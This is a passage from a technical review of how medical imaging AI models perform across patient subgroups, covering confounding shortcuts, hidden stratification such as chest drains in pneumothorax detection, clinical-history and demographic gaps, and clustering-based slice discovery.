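Similar clues existed within a single hospital. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers discovered only later, by looking through the images themselves, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

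Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, used matching to look for shortcuts. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. From the images alone, their models predicted all 19 of the other variables they tested better than chance, including the scanner model (AUROC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). The team then tested the fracture model on sets of about 410 X-rays, half of them with fractures.

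| How the team chose X-rays without a fracture | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables, such as scanner and order priority | 0.52 |

The confidence interval for the last result is 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have done no better than guessing. Matching on age and sex alone would have missed the problem. The fall from 0.67 to 0.52 is also harder to attribute to sicker patients than the drop in Wang and colleagues' study, because the make of a scanner is not a feature of a patient's illness. Order priority is more ambiguous, since doctors may prioritize patients with severe fractures that are easier to see.

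The fracture model was weak. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, processed it with a network trained on everyday photographs and reduced the output to ten numbers. Only 572 of the training images showed a fracture. With so little information about the bone, the model may have had little to learn from except the patient's circumstances.

Badgeley and colleagues also tested a stronger hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide. It located the hip joint and then processed it at much higher resolution, and it was trained on twice as many images. Its AUROC was 0.99 both on a random sample and after matching. This test was less demanding, because fewer variables were available for matching and all the patients came from emergency departments. Even so, it shows that matching does not always lower AUROC, which will barely fall if a model separates positives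 from negatives almost perfectly in every group.

The difference matters to a doctor who uses the image model's score. The same study simulated a doctor who combines that score with the patient's age, symptoms and other details as if they were independent evidence. This gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from the image and the patient details together. The simulated doctor did slightly worse with the same information because part of the image score repeated what the doctor already knew.

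### How Wang and colleagues' interpretation changed

The first version of Wang and colleagues' study, from September 2025, included only the matched evaluation. It suggested that the model's ability to infer history, a possible shortcut, might account for much of its apparent diagnostic power. The conference version, from June 2026, added reweighting and shifted the emphasis. In its abstract, Wang and colleagues write that high-risk cases "present a fundamentally more difficult visual classification task". In the discussion, they do not settle on a mechanism.

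The change is reasonable given the small effect of reweighting. A shortcut alone also cannot easily explain the lower AUROC among high-risk patients. If everyone in a group had the same history, inferring it would not help the model rank them, so a gap between two such groups would need another cause. But the actual risk groups are less uniform. In the lowest-risk quarter, one patient's pre-test probability can be many times another's even though both are small, so traces of history might still help the model there.

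However, "fundamentally more difficult" is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Two networks trained in the same way on the same hospital's data did worse on high-risk patients, but a better model might not. Label errors could also lower the measured AUROC in that group without making the images harder to read. Showing that the difficulty lies in the images would require a comparison with other readers and more reliable labels.

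### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most direct comparison would have radiologists read X-rays from each risk group without seeing the patient's history. The correct answers should come from an independent standard, such as a CT scan from the same day, because the original reports may reflect what the reporting radiologists knew about the patient. If the radiologists' accuracy fell as much as the model's, the images would probably be harder to read. If it stayed the same, the problem would more likely be in the model. Radiologists can also draw conclusions from a visible pacemaker, so the study should record how they reached their answers.

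A simpler check tests whether AUROC falls only because patients in a group have similar risks. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (2016) describes the model-based c-statistic, the AUROC to expect if a model's predicted probabilities are correct. It uses no actual outcomes. For patients i and j with predicted probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, the probability that i has the finding and j does not is pᵢ × (1 − pⱼ). Each ordered pair of patients gets this weight, and the expected AUROC is the weighted share of pairs in which pᵢ is higher than pⱼ, with ties counting as half.

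Suppose a model gives every low-risk patient in the two-stratum example a probability of 0.05 and every high-risk patient 0.40. The expected AUROC is 0.751 overall but only 0.5 within each stratum. It falls only because risk doesn't vary within a stratum, and the probabilities are still correct on average. For edema, a researcher could compute the expected AUROC in each risk group and compare it with the observed values of 0.900 and 0.812. An observed value well below the expected one would mean that the model's probabilities are less informative in that group than they would be if they were well calibrated.

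Poor calibration can distort this benchmark. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* (2019) describes a version that first adjusts the predictions to fit the outcomes in the new patients. Wang and colleagues found the largest calibration errors in the highest-risk quarter, so this version would be safer. Neither version can rule out a shortcut, because a model that relies on history can still be well calibrated in every group.

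Retraining would address the shortcut more directly, much as Zech and colleagues did when they changed the pneumonia rates at each hospital. Researchers could train a second model on data weighted so that history does not predict the label, which means inferring history would not help the model on average. If it beat the original on the reweighted test set, the original had probably learned to rely on history at the expense of signs of disease. If both models lost the same amount of AUROC, a more likely cause would be how patients with long histories look in the images.

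Researchers can also alter the images. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image (2026)* tests models that read images and text by covering the part of an X-ray relevant to a finding. It reports that models given only text were about as accurate as models that also had the image. Covering parts of an X-ray could also show whether an image classifier responds to history. If covering the fluid at the base of the lungs barely changed a patient's effusion score but covering a pacemaker lowered it, the model would be relying on a shortcut. Haziness or an enlarged heart is harder to cover without also hiding signs of disease.

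Repeated X-rays of the same person offer another test, because the patient's earlier history stays the same while the edema comes and goes. A model that detects the edema itself should give higher scores on the days when it is present. Radiologists would need to label each image again, since a routine follow-up report may not mention an unchanged finding.

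## Other kinds of history: treatment, reason for the scan and place of care

Wang and colleagues needed language models to extract each patient's history from free-text notes, but other parts of a history are easier to record. A radiologist can see whether a patient has a chest drain, a nurse can ask about earlier tuberculosis, and hospital systems show which department ordered a scan. Researchers who split their results by such facts have found that some models do worse in patients with known disease and others do better.

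### Pneumothorax with and without a chest drain

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for poor performance in a subgroup that the labels and the average score do not reveal. One label often covers several kinds of case, and the average mostly reflects the common kinds. The Adelaide hip-fracture model, whose AUROC stayed at 0.99 after matching, detected 98.1% of all fractures in its test set but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones.

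The team found a larger gap in a pneumothorax classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, a public dataset of 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. While reviewing the model's errors, a radiologist noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, and then sorted the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they had one.

| Pneumothorax cases | Share of cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
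| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| All | 100% | 0.87 | |

A drain is the usual treatment for a pneumothorax, so a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis. Treated cases are usually benign, but an untreated pneumothorax can kill. For a hospital that wants software to warn staff about unnoticed cases, the relevant figure is therefore the AUROC of 0.77 for untreated cases, even though four out of five cases in the test set had been treated.

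The model did better on patients with known disease, which is the opposite of most of Wang and colleagues' results. A drain is easy to see, and images showing one were usually labelled positive in this dataset.

The published figures leave the size of the gap somewhat uncertain. If both groups of cases were compared with the same X-rays without pneumothorax, the overall AUROC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 ≈ 0.91, not the published 0.87. Group size may also explain much of the difference in positive predictive value. If the same false alarms count against both groups and the model detects an equal share of each, a value of 0.90 for the drained cases implies about 0.69 for the others, because there are fewer of them.

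The comparison alone doesn't prove that the model used drains, since treated and untreated cases may differ in other ways. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) tested this more directly on the Stanford X-rays. A pneumothorax model performed differently for men and women when the data kept their original mix of cases with and without drains (p < 0.001). After the researchers balanced the training and test data by drain, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). They conclude that drains caused much of the sex gap found in earlier studies, though a small gap could remain. An audit by sex alone would not have revealed this main cause.

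*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses ChestX-ray14 for its main analysis. Because that dataset's positive labels include images taken after treatment, the team repeated the analysis on another dataset, in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

### A commercial model that did as well without drains

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, looked for the same weakness in Annalise CXR, a commercial system that detects 124 findings, including chest drains. They used 2,557 chest X-ray studies, 57% from an Australian radiology provider and the rest from MIMIC-CXR. Three chest radiologists decided whether each study showed a pneumothorax. They could consult the patient's earlier and later images, the reports and any CT scans, so their labels are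 much more reliable than ones software extracts from reports.

| Group | Cases of simple pneumothorax | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 166 | 0.981 (0.976–0.986) |
| No chest drain | 65 | 0.986 (0.979–0.992) |
| No fracture or rib removal | 130 | 0.979 (0.972–0.986) |
| Patient not upright | 64 | 0.968 (0.954–0.980) |

The model did no worse without a drain. Its AUROC for tension pneumothorax without a drain was 0.998, based on 39 cases. In a tension pneumothorax, trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe to one side, and the patient needs treatment immediately.

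A model could have gained a lot from recognizing drains in this test set. Of the studies with a simple pneumothorax, 61% showed a drain, compared with 7% of the others, so ranking studies only by whether they showed a drain would give an AUROC of about 0.77. But recognizing drains can't explain an AUROC of 0.986 among patients who had no drain.

Seah and colleagues credit the training labels, since a model that learns drains and pneumothorax as separate findings is less likely to confuse them. They add that the group with the lowest AUROC, patients who were lying or half-sitting, was the only one that the training labels did not cover. This is weak support, because air in the chest is harder to see when a patient is lying down, whatever labels the model was trained on.

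The company behind the software, Annalise.ai, funded the study. Nine of the 11 authors, not including Oakden-Rayner, worked for the company or were on secondment there. The test patients came from the same population as the training patients, so the results may not carry over to other hospitals.

The test was also lenient, because a subgroup passed if its AUROC was unlikely to be more than 0.05 below the overall figure. A drop of 0.05 would more than triple the share of wrongly ordered pairs, from 1.9% to 6.9%. The actual differences were much smaller, but the study did not report an AUROC for patients who had drains. Pairs in which both patients had drains make up less than 5% of the total, so poor performance on them would barely affect the overall figure. Doctors often X-ray these patients again to see whether the air has gone, and the published results don't show how well the model detects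 any that remains.

### Prostate MRI by reason for the scan

PROBE-AI tested a commercial prostate MRI tool from Siemens Healthineers, and its results were presented at the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) meeting in Chicago in December 2026. *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, 2026) reports that Knott and colleagues ran the tool on scans of 600 men with suspected or confirmed prostate cancer. They measured how well it detected clinically significant cancer, meaning cancer serious enough that it may need treatment.

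| Group | Men | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Never biopsied | 358 | 0.832 |
| Earlier biopsy negative | 119 | 0.822 |
| Active surveillance | 123 | 0.707 |
| All | 600 | 0.813 |

The tool was much less accurate for men under active surveillance, in which doctors monitor a known cancer, usually a low-risk one, and treat it only if it gets worse. The overall AUROC mostly reflects the other two groups, which make up 80% of the sample. An earlier negative biopsy made almost no difference to the tool's accuracy.

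The spectrum effect may explain the gap. Men under surveillance who have no significant cancer often have a small, low-grade one, which may look suspicious on MRI. Many never-biopsied men without significant cancer, by contrast, probably have no cancer at all. Men with large, aggressive tumors have usually left surveillance for treatment, so any significant cancers that remain may be harder to see.

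The tool's specificity was as low as 32% in the surveillance group, so it flagged about two thirds of the men in that group who did not have significant cancer. Sensitivity was 93.3%, apparently across the whole sample. If sensitivity was the same in the surveillance group, a flag would multiply the odds of significant cancer by only about 1.4. A doctor could reasonably ignore such a flag in a man already known to have cancer.

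Hall gives no confidence intervals. If 40% of the surveillance group had significant cancer, the interval for their AUROC would be roughly 0.61 to 0.80. The tool probably performs worse in this group, but the difference could be much smaller or larger than the published one.

The pattern is different in breast imaging. A study presented at the 2025 European Congress of Radiology, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Repurposed AI boosts breast cancer detection in diverse patient groups*, applied one threshold to women who had mammograms for different reasons.

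| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No symptoms | 92% | 50% |
| Symptoms | 96% | 77% |
| Earlier breast cancer | 81% | 67% |

Women with symptoms such as a lump normally have a higher pre-test probability of cancer than women without symptoms. In Wang and colleagues' data, a global threshold gave higher-risk patients better sensitivity but worse specificity. Here, both were better in women with symptoms. Cancers that cause symptoms tend to be larger, which could explain the higher sensitivity. The higher specificity is harder to explain, and the asymptomatic women may not have been typical of those who attend screening. The threshold was meant to flag the highest 10% of scores, but it flagged half of the asymptomatic women who did not have cancer.

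### Earlier tuberculosis and HIV

The clearest evidence on earlier disease comes from three clinics in Lusaka, Zambia. *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* (Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues, 2024) tested a tuberculosis detector on 1,827 adults who had symptoms, lived with a tuberculosis patient or had just been diagnosed with HIV. Staff took each person's medical history at the visit, and 301 people reported earlier tuberculosis treatment. The study excluded anyone who was still in treatment or had been treated within the past year.

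The detector's AUROC was 0.89 (0.86 to 0.93) for people without an earlier tuberculosis diagnosis and 0.76 (0.66 to 0.85) for people with one. Laboratory sputum tests determined who had active disease, so radiologists knowing a patient's history when they wrote their reports can't explain this gap.

Ten radiologists also read the images without any clinical information. Their sensitivity was similar in both groups, but their specificity was substantially lower for people who had previously had tuberculosis. This suggests that, for tuberculosis, the images themselves are part of the problem. Healed tuberculosis can leave scars that resemble active disease. A similar test would show whether Wang and colleagues' high-risk X-rays are harder to read.

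HIV, by contrast, lowered the detector's sensitivity. At the high-sensitivity threshold, sensitivity was 90% in HIV-negative people and 82% in HIV-positive people, and specificity was 72% and 65%. The radiologists' average sensitivity fell even more, from 83% to 66%. Kazemzadeh and colleagues expected this, because people with both HIV and tuberculosis more often have unusual or normal-looking X-rays. A global threshold therefore doesn't always detect more cases in patients with more illness, since the other illness can hide the signs of the disease.

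### Earlier breast biopsies and breast cancer

A mammography study did not measure women's earlier history, although its results seem to show that a model misses slightly more in women who have never had a biopsy. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on small regions cut from mammograms to distinguish those a radiologist had marked for follow-up from those that looked normal. The network's AUROC was 0.975 on 13,390 test regions from 5,404 patients.

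The study lists "never biopsied" as a pathology outcome, alongside "benign" and "cancer". This label appears to describe what happened after a radiologist marked the region, so a doctor would not have known it before the mammogram. A region may have gone without a biopsy because further images were reassuring, in which case it probably looked less suspicious from the start. A miss also means that the network did not flag a region that a radiologist had marked, and few of the marked regions turned out to be cancer.

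| Outcome for the marked region | AUROC | Share of marked regions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Never biopsied | 0.974 | 7.5% |
| Benign biopsy | 0.977 | 4.5% |
| Cancer | 0.980 | 6.2% |

Woo and colleagues report a risk ratio of 1.079 for never-biopsied regions compared with benign ones, or about 8% more misses, after adjusting for age, race, breast density and the type of abnormality. This figure is probably too low, because the raw miss rates differ by a factor of about 1.7, and the standard conversion of the study's adjusted odds ratio gives a risk ratio close to that. But the absolute difference is only three percentage points, and the AUROCs are almost identical.

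Previous breast cancer is a better candidate for a stratum, because the patient and her doctor know about it before the scan. Screening was less sensitive in these women even without AI. AuntMinnie's *Mammo screening less effective in women with cancer histories* reports that mammography detected 65.4% of cancers in women who had had breast cancer before and 76.5% in a matched group who had not. Cancer was almost twice as common in the first group (10.5 versus 5.8 per 1,000 screens). Diagnostic Imaging (2025) also lists previous breast cancer among the factors that made missed cancers more likely in diagnostic mammograms. Lower AI sensitivity in these women would therefore not necessarily be a fault of the software.

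Diagnostic Imaging's *Can Mammography-Based AI Enhance Breast MRI Use in Patients with Intermediate Risk* reports that most makers of mammography AI advise against using it in women who have had breast cancer, because surgery can leave scars and calcium deposits. It also reports an AUROC of 0.81 in such women, which the researchers considered excellent.

Other studies compared AI with radiologists in these patients. In RSNA's *AI May Improve Cancer Detection After Mastectomy*, 111 of 4,184 women had a new cancer in the remaining breast. AI detected 65.8% of these cancers and radiologists 55.0%, but AI's specificity was lower (91.5% against 98.1%). At these rates, AI found 12 more cancers and raised about 270 more false alarms. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (2026) compared 454 women who developed cancer in the other breast with 454 survivors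 who did not. AI detected 59.7% of the cancers, and radiologists detected 53.5% from the mammograms alone.

These two studies can help a clinic decide whether to use AI for breast cancer survivors, but they included no women without a history of breast cancer, so they can't show whether AI performs worse for survivors. The same is true of *Evaluating the Performance of Mammogram-Based AI Risk Model* (Ogunlade, Dakkak and colleagues, 2026), which tested predictions of a new cancer within a year of a negative mammogram.

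### Place of care

In *The Subgroup Imperative*, Ahluwalia, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) examined how well chest X-ray classifiers generalize to subgroups defined by the patient, the care setting and the pathology. Covering all three is important because they overlap. For example, emergency patients may differ from outpatients in age, severity of illness and X-ray findings, so any of these differences could cause a gap in performance between the two settings.

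Place of care can also change which model is best. RSNA describes a comparison of eight lung cancer prediction models in which none was the most accurate for every group of patients. The models generalized poorly to clinical settings and sites unlike those in their training data. Li, one of the researchers, gave the example of a model trained on healthy people in a screening program and then used to assess a different kind of patient. A hospital clinic that follows up suspicious lung nodules could therefore choose the wrong model if it relied on how models performed in screening.

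It is hard to predict from the setting alone whether a model will do better or worse. In Munich, the chest X-ray system detected more effusions in inpatients than in outpatients at similar specificity, while the Stanford seizure detector performed about equally well inside and outside adult intensive care. Human readers' performance also varies by setting. In the diagnostic mammography study, readers at academic centers missed more cancers even after the researchers accounted for other factors, perhaps because these centers see more difficult cases.

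### Choosing a history variable

In *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) say that any subgroup analysis needs data that identify who belongs to each group, and groups large enough for meaningful results. They also say that developers should explain why and how they chose the groups. A history variable should also be known before the scan and be able to change a decision.

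The biopsy outcomes in the mammography study fail the first of these tests. So do many of the fractures in the Annalise study, because radiologists identified them on the same X-ray that the model analyzed. Like the event types in the seizure study, these groups are more useful to developers than to doctors. A chest drain passes the first test if the treatment record shows that the drain was already in place.

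Information is easiest to record reliably when staff already enter it for every patient. *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI* (Willemink, 2026) describes a study in which Chavoshi and colleagues evaluated a commercial detector for bleeding in the brain on 101,944 head CT scans from 17 hospitals and analyzed the results by care setting, among other factors. Few teams could label that many scans by hand. A history of tuberculosis is harder to record reliably because it depends on what patients remember and report. Some causes of failure are not recorded at all, such as the subtle differences in image quality that *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) tries to detect.

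A variable can change a decision only if the clinic has another option for the patients it identifies. In Zambia, a clinic could ask about earlier tuberculosis and send anyone who has had it straight for a molecular sputum test, since the X-ray is less informative for them. The sputum test costs at least ten times as much as the X-ray, so this makes more sense for the one in six people who have been treated before than for everyone. A urology clinic could keep using the prostate tool for first scans but leave surveillance scans to its radiologists.

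## Clinical, demographic and algorithmically discovered groups compared

Auditors can group test patients by clinical history, but they more often use age, sex, race or insurance, because they want to know whether a model's errors affect some people more than others. Researchers have also started to use software to search for groups in which a model does badly, in case the cause is something nobody recorded. These approaches can give very different results for the same model, partly because of how researchers form the groups.

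### Racial gaps in error rates but not in AUROC

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on the Boston, Stanford and NIH datasets and on all three combined. They focused on the label "no finding", which applies when a report is positive for none of the listed diseases. They defined underdiagnosis as a false positive for this label, where the model classifies a sick patient as healthy.

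With one threshold for everyone, underdiagnosis in the Boston data was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Rates were often higher still for people in two of these groups. In the NIH data, rates were highest among men and patients over 80, although few test patients were that old. A later audit of a vision-language model, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, found that underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

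In most of the data Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues examined, the groups with the most missed disease also had the fewest false alarms. They argued that random errors would have raised both rates, so the model must be selectively labeling these patients healthy. But the same pattern appears whenever one group's scores shift relative to a shared threshold, even if the model ranks patients equally well in every group.

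Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, found such shifts in the Boston and Stanford data. They set one threshold to give an overall false-positive rate of 20%. They then resampled the test patients so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. The table shows their Boston results.

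| Boston test patients | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| "No finding", AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| "No finding", false-positive rate | 19% | 25% |
| "No finding", false-positive rate after resampling | 20% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion, AUROC | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Pleural effusion, false-positive rate | 22% | 15% |
| Pleural effusion, false-positive rate after resampling | 22% | 16% |

The model misclassified as healthy a quarter of Black patients with a finding and about a fifth of white patients with one, although its AUROC was the same for both groups. Resampling nearly closed this gap. A change in prevalence alone cannot alter a false-positive rate, so the improvement probably came from matching the patients' ages and, perhaps, the mix of diseases. Resampling barely changed the gap for effusion. A model trained at Stanford and tested in Boston also had "no finding" false-positive rates of 19% for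 white patients and 25% for Black patients, so the gap probably depends more on the test patients than on the hospital that supplied the training data.

Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, repeated the audit with a newly trained model and 1,757 Boston X-rays, chosen so that five racial groups had roughly equal numbers of cases for each label. They again found a significant racial gap in specificity for "no finding" but no significant gap in AUROC. The ROC curves for Black and white patients were similar, but the shared threshold put the two groups at different points on them. A test set of this size could miss a modest difference in AUROC, but the result agrees with the much larger study by Glocker and colleagues.

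Moving a group's threshold can correct a shifted threshold, but a real loss of discrimination needs a different remedy. Wang and colleagues found both problems in high-risk patients with edema, so an audit that reported only error rates at one threshold would have missed one of them.

Some demographic gaps are also not explained by the choice of threshold alone. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested a foundation model, a large pretrained network whose output other developers use as input for their own classifiers. The study resampled the Stanford test patients in the same way and measured sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. This measure was 10.7% to 11.6% below the average across groups for effusion in Black patients, and 6.8% to 7.8% below it for "no finding" in women. The foundation model's gaps in AUROC were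 also larger than those of an ordinary classifier trained on the same data.

### Groups found by clustering

Slice discovery software searches for groups of images on which a model performs poorly. Usually, a network first converts each image into an embedding, and a clustering algorithm then groups images with similar embeddings. The researcher measures the model's performance in each cluster and examines the worst ones to find out what their images have in common. This method doesn't require the hospital to have recorded the cause of the failure.

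*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test on real chest X-rays. The team trained a classifier for cardiomegaly on a version of the Stanford dataset with 223,228 images and unusually detailed metadata. They clustered the images using the classifier's predictions and embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on everyday pictures and captions. They fitted 15 clusters on the validation images, assigned the 22,281 test images to them, and compared the clusters with 17 groups defined by metadata such as sex, age, race, body mass index (BMI) and the angle of the X-ray.

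| | Metadata groups | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Images per group | 711–18,894 | 223–4,354 |
| Prevalence of cardiomegaly | 10–24% | 8–61% |
| Accuracy | 0.80–0.94 | 0.61–0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39–0.60 | 0.10–0.98 |
| AUROC | 0.82–0.88 | 0.67–0.89 |

Bissoto and colleagues give these ranges in their text, but their detailed table has slightly higher AUROCs for two metadata groups: 0.90 for X-rays taken from back to front and 0.91 for patients with a pneumothorax.

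They conclude that clustering reveals larger gaps than metadata does. For AUROC, this conclusion depends almost entirely on one group, the only one of the 15 whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the other patients. In that group, sensitivity was 0.98 and specificity 0.02, so the classifier flagged about 98% of the images whether or not the heart was enlarged. The group consists largely of patients whom the classifier had already flagged, because the classifier's predictions were one of the inputs to the clustering.

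Selecting patients by their score lowers AUROC even if the model is no worse for them. For the ten invented patients scored earlier for pleural effusion, the model orders 20 of 24 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.83. If we split them at a score of 0.6, the top four include three patients with an effusion and one without, and the model orders two of those three pairs correctly (0.67). Among the other six, it orders three of five pairs correctly (0.60). Both values are below 0.83 because the split discards the 16 pairs with one patient in each group, 15 of which the model had ordered correctly.

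The effect is large enough to explain the result for cardiomegaly. With the bell-curve approximation used earlier, a model with the classifier's overall AUROC of 0.86 would have an AUROC of about 0.69 among the patients it flags. The group's observed AUROC was 0.67, with a confidence interval of about 0.64 to 0.70.

The group's low accuracy is also misleading. When a model flags nearly everyone in a group, its accuracy is roughly the share of flags that are right, which was 61% here. The published results imply that about 58% of the classifier's flags were right across the whole test set, so its flags in the "worst" group were about as reliable as its flags overall.

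Without this group, the AUROCs of the discovered groups range from 0.77 to 0.89, and many are small enough that chance could explain part of that spread. Groups with mostly low scores must also have low sensitivity at a fixed threshold. Sensitivity was 0.17 in one group that Bissoto and colleagues describe as mostly negative predictions.

Clustering on image features alone can have a similar effect if it sorts patients by risk. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) grouped photographs of skin lesions into seven clusters in which the share of malignant lesions ranged from 0% to 66%. AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.82 in the six clusters where it could be calculated, compared with an average overall AUROC of 0.88 for the same kind of model across the study's datasets. The clusters matched age and sex only weakly, yet training the model to do well in all of them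 narrowed demographic gaps for most of the training methods tested.

### What clustering can find and what it misses

Clustering can still uncover real causes of failure. Bissoto and colleagues added a bright vertical line and a hospital tag to some images, making both marks more common in patients with cardiomegaly. Their method isolated every combination of the two marks without any information about them. In the real data, it found a group of images with many pacemakers. The classifier's accuracy on this group was only 0.76, although its AUROC was 0.87, slightly above average. When the team retrained the classifier to improve its worst results across this group and the remaining patients, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. That gain is uncertain because only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations.

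Turning a cluster into clinical advice is harder. The classifier found only 10% of the cardiomegaly cases in a group with many high-BMI men, and Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors assess such patients manually. But sensitivity among all patients with a BMI above 40 was 47%, the same as in the whole test set, so a rule based on BMI alone would be unlikely to pick out the patients the classifier misses. Other groups had no clear description. Two that the team could describe only as having support devices differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity.

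The groups also depend on the network that produces the embeddings. When the team replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images and text, they found similar performance gaps but different groups. Four of the new groups were associated with lung disease, compared with none before. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* notes that training also teaches networks to ignore irrelevant variation between images, so an embedding may lack the detail that causes a failure, such as a slight difference in image quality.

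Adding text to images can help find the groups a model fails on if the text records the cause of the failure. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) planted known weaknesses in classifiers trained on Boston X-rays, then searched for them using images, reports and metadata. They measured the share of the ten images most strongly assigned to a cluster that belonged to the failing group. When the classifier had seen too few side-view images with cardiomegaly, this share was 91% using metadata alone and 62% using images alone. This weakness was easy to find from metadata because the metadata lists the view.

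When the planted weakness was wrong training labels, only three of the seven combinations did better than looking at all the errors together, and metadata alone often produced no usable cluster. This weakness matters for chest X-rays because so many of their labels come from software. Radiology reports are also a poor substitute for clinical context, since radiologists write them after seeing the image.

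Discovered groups, like the event types in the seizure study, are therefore more useful to developers than to doctors, who can't identify them before the scan. A hospital could assign a patient to a cluster after the scan and warn the doctor, but for a group like the worst one in the cardiomegaly study, the doctor would learn little more from the warning than that the model had flagged the patient.

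### How clinical variables can account for a demographic gap

*Slicing Through Bias* used clustering to investigate why pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women even when the training data contained equal numbers of both, which earlier researchers could not explain. The team clustered images with and without pneumothorax separately and ranked the clusters by Brier score, since AUROC cannot be calculated in a group that contains only positives or only negatives.

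The share of patients with chest drains in the worst clusters differed from the average, so the team suspected that the models treated a drain as a sign of pneumothorax. In both sexes, the models gave higher scores to patients with a drain, whether or not they had a pneumothorax.

Among patients without a pneumothorax in the Stanford data, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain, so a model that relied on drains would raise more false alarms in men. The sex gap was no longer significant once the team equalized the share of patients with drains. For atelectasis, the clusters suggested that heart monitor cables played a similar role. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of a sample from the worst cluster and 10% of a sample from the best. The team did not test whether balancing the cables would close the sex gap for atelectasis.

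Clinical variables don't account for every demographic gap. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that the internal features of disease models contain information about age, race and sex. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much such information matters in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They removed one patient characteristic at a time from the embeddings of six models, retrained a simple classifier and measured the fall in AUROC. Removing information about heart failure lowered AUROC by 0.018 on average, compared with 0.0015 for race and less than 0.001 for sex.

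Removing information about heart disease from these models did not narrow the racial gap, as it should have if heart disease explained the gap. The average difference in AUROC between the best and worst of four racial groups rose from 0.071 to 0.079, and removing race as well made no difference. The method removes only information that a linear formula can recover, so some traces of race and heart disease remained. The gap may also be partly noise, because no racial group did consistently worse. Averaged over all findings, the groups' AUROCs lay between 0.752 and 0.767.

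### Whether gaps need causal assumptions

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model, trained on unlimited and representative data, will usually perform differently in groups that differ in their diseases or circumstances. A performance gap alone therefore doesn't show that a model is unfair. To interpret the gap, an auditor needs assumptions about what causes the groups to differ.

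Two of their cases apply directly to X-rays, where disease causes the signs in the image. Under label shift, the case van Amsterdam described, groups differ only in how common the disease is, so an image-only model has the same sensitivity, specificity and AUROC in each. Under presentation shift, the disease is equally common in each group, but images of patients with the same label differ between groups, so sensitivity and specificity can differ even for the best possible model.

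Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to test such explanations. An auditor chooses a variable, such as age, and reweights the whole test population so that its ages match those of one group. If the model's weighted performance equals its actual performance in that group, differences in age can explain the gap. The gap may still be harmful or avoidable. For example, a network that detects faint edema poorly would do worse in groups where faint edema is common. Differences in severity would then explain the gap, even if a better network could close it.

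The objection applies equally to clinical strata, because saying that high-risk patients are harder to classify is as much a causal claim as saying that a model is biased against a racial group. Wang and colleagues' model raised more false alarms among high-risk patients. Label shift alone can't explain this, and the stratified results don't show which of the other possible causes is responsible.

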